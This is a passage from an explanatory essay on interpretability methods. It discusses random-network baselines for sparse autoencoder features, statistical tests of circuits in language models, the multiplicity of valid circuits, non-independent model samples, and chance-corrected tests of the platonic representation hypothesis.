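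Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

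That last control suggests that an autoencoder can find features for individual tokens in a random network because the network still turns the same token into much the same activation each time. A language model can describe such features easily. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The usual score doesn't detect this difference between the features.

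The features that matched almost perfectly between Pythia and Mamba usually fired on one particular token. Two untrained models that use the same tokens might share many such features. Claims of universality should therefore be checked by matching the features of two randomised models, which would show how many matches arise without training.

As alternatives to complete randomisation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists randomising a single block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, and using a partly trained model. Randomising one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. A rotation preserves all the information in a layer but scrambles its neurons, so it tests whether the individual neurons are special. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison between real neurons and random mixtures. As with motifs, the meaning of "more than chance"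 depends on what is randomised.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied this approach to six known circuits. Two came from transformers built to run a known program. The other four came from trained models: the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, a circuit for choosing a later year ("The war lasted from 1973 to 19…"), and one for completing code documentation.

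Three strict tests checked whether the circuit performed as well as the whole model, whether the rest of the model lost all information relevant to the task when the circuit was removed, and whether every edge in the circuit mattered. The third test involved adding a random path to the circuit and measuring the effect of removing one of that path's edges. An edge of the original circuit counted as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than removing the edge from the random path.

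The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the second and third, the documentation circuit passed only the third, and the later-year and indirect-object circuits passed none. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit could be removed without harm, as could about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes if the test finds no significant fault, so a test with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their first two tests miss a real fault. The two trained circuits that did best were also small and came from toy models.

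A more lenient test compared each circuit with 100 random circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. Circuits were ranked by how close their scores on the task came to those of the whole model. To pass, a circuit had to beat significantly more than 90% of the random circuits, which in practice means at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed when the random circuits contained 30% of the edges. All four are therefore far from random, though none meets the ideal.

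The researchers also found a fault in a common type of ablation, which replaces activations with those from an altered text. With this method, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object circuit or the later-year circuit, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. The anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead, so the damage from an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the missing part.

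### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes such tests may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

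Each circuit also allowed many interpretations. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". A researcher can assign such steps to neurons by deciding which activations count as 0 and which as 1. An average of 536 assignments fitted each circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one small network. The median number rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

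Some of these explanations may differ only in trivial ways, and a toy network is very different from a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept the second point but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem, since one extra neuron is hardly a reason to reject a completely different explanation.

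Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing circuits in GPT-2 itself. They used an optimisation program to select a small set of edges that could do the indirect-object task with all other edges set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. The researchers also found a circuit with just three edges, and for each of those edges they could also find good circuits that left it out.

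Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to chance, but the edge counts suggest otherwise. The full graph has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets of these sizes would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46 edges

The two circuits shared twice as many edges as random sets would, even though the program penalised sharing. Random sets are an imperfect comparison because a working circuit has to link the input to the output, which restricts the choice of edges. Still, the overlap may be a sign that some edges are hard to replace.

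Chen and colleagues argue that the competing circuits coexist in normal operation and are not just backups that take over after damage. Their experiment is better evidence that alternative circuits exist than that they coexist in this way. A set of edges that works when the other 96% are switched off may not be the set the intact model relies on. The optimiser also had a lot of freedom, since it could switch each of 32,500 edges on or off. Running the same search on a randomised GPT-2 would show how much of the result could come from that freedom alone. The researchers conclude that each circuit is one valid description among many, not that circuits are meaningless.

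Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits using a search with no penalty for overlap, and the heads it repeatedly selected were largely the expected ones. In every model except the smallest, the odds of belonging to the shared core were at least six times as high for heads with the induction attention pattern as for other heads. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with this pattern belonged to the core. Although a penalised search can show that alternatives exist, an unpenalised one may still select the same components repeatedly.

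When models have many valid circuits, neither a difference nor a similarity between the circuits found in two models is strong evidence about whether they share a mechanism. Two models with the same mechanism may yield different circuits, since a second search of the first model could also yield a different circuit. Similar circuits may be found because the researchers had many to choose from. Two networks with 85 perfect circuits each offer 7,225 pairs, and the best match will look good even if the typical match does not. A fair comparison would fix the search procedure in advance and measure how much its results vary within one model before comparing two.

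### Models are not independent samples

Loops that descend from one ancestral loop are not separate evidence of convergence, which is why Conant and Wagner sorted them into families. Language models have a similar problem. Most are transformers, many learn from the same web text, and models in one series often differ only in size. A circuit that appears in 34 such models has not passed 34 independent tests. If the results for any two of n models have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

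n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With n = 34 and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, this is about two.

Separating the causes of a recurring circuit requires changing one thing at a time, and the simplest thing to change is the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that studies of single heads often don't establish whether those heads are representative, so it retrains the same model with different seeds and compares the heads' attention patterns. These patterns describe relations between tokens, so they have the same meaning in every model. A head that appears with one seed but not with another can't be a necessary result of the architecture and the data.

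A head that appears with every seed might still be a product of the shared architecture or the shared training. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba changed the architecture and kept the training data. Mamba still performs induction, so the ability doesn't require attention heads. HAPAX kept the architecture but removed the direct reward for copying, and strong induction heads almost disappeared. This indicates that the architecture alone doesn't produce these heads in the usual numbers. Xiong and colleagues used similar controls in their simulated evolution. Training on text that rarely repeats itself would be a further test, because it would change the data but not the training rule.

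Together, these experiments suggest that induction recurs because it helps models predict ordinary text and several architectures can learn it. The regularity is real even if it depends on shared training data. But it supports only the claim that models trained to predict similar text learn similar circuits, which is narrower than universality in the broad sense. To find out how much further the claim extends, researchers could train several architectures on several kinds of data, with a few seeds for each combination, and test every model in the same way.

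### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, perhaps the broadest claim about similarity between models. They argued that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Similar representations don't require similar circuits, but the debate about this hypothesis shows how a null model can change a conclusion.

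Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can appear more similar without being so. One is width. Suppose two models represent n examples with vectors of d₁ and d₂ unrelated numbers. There are d₁d₂ pairs of numbers, and with standardised values the squared covariance of each pair averages 1/(n − 1) by chance, so the total is

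d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

and not zero. Common similarity measures build on this total, and their chance level rises with width if the number of examples stays the same. The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match, just as larger models have more chances of a lucky head.

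Their correction shuffles the examples, so that an image is no longer paired with its own caption. It applies the same shuffle to every layer, finds the best match between layers again, and repeats this to obtain a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and zero if the threshold is 0.6.

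Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the researchers no longer saw a systematic increase. A measure based on nearest neighbours was almost unaffected, with a correlation of about 0.85 both times. It is the share of the ten images the vision model places closest to a given image whose captions are also among the ten the language model places closest to that image's caption. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%, whatever the width of the models.

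They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are similar, but not on how far apart things are. This weaker claim, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, is compatible with the original one but doesn't imply it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same correction, which includes repeating the search for the best pair of layers.

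The shuffle can show whether the two sets of representations are related, but not why. A vision model and a language model may agree because both reflect the world, or because people wrote the captions to describe what the images show. Some of the vision models were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, so its designers partly trained it to agree with language. The correction removes a false trend, but the remaining agreement has several possible causes, as the excess of feed-forward loops did.

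### Does a causal test make frequency irrelevant?

Researchers who study circuits can reply that their claims about function don't depend on how often a circuit recurs. If removing a component abolishes a behaviour and restoring it brings the behaviour back, the component has a function in that model, whether or not any other model has one like it. This reply is sound, and such tests are an advantage over the early motif studies, in which researchers inferred function from counts. Mangan and colleagues made the same kind of argument when they removed a binding site from the galactose loop.

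Ablation experiments still need comparisons. Ablating a component has to damage the behaviour in question more than removing random components of the same kind would, and more than it damages other behaviours. Redundancy can hide a component's contribution, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that it also lets many incompatible explanations fit the same experiments.

The larger gap is in generality, because a causal test shows what a component does in one model, on the inputs the researchers used. Suppose they repeat the test on eight models drawn at random from a population and find the circuit in all eight. If a share s of the population has the circuit, the chance of this result is s⁸, which is 5% when s is 69%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, nearly a third of the population could still lack the circuit. If they found it in all of 34 models, about 8% could still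 lack it. Real samples support weaker conclusions, because researchers choose models that are open and easy to study, and many of those models are closely related.
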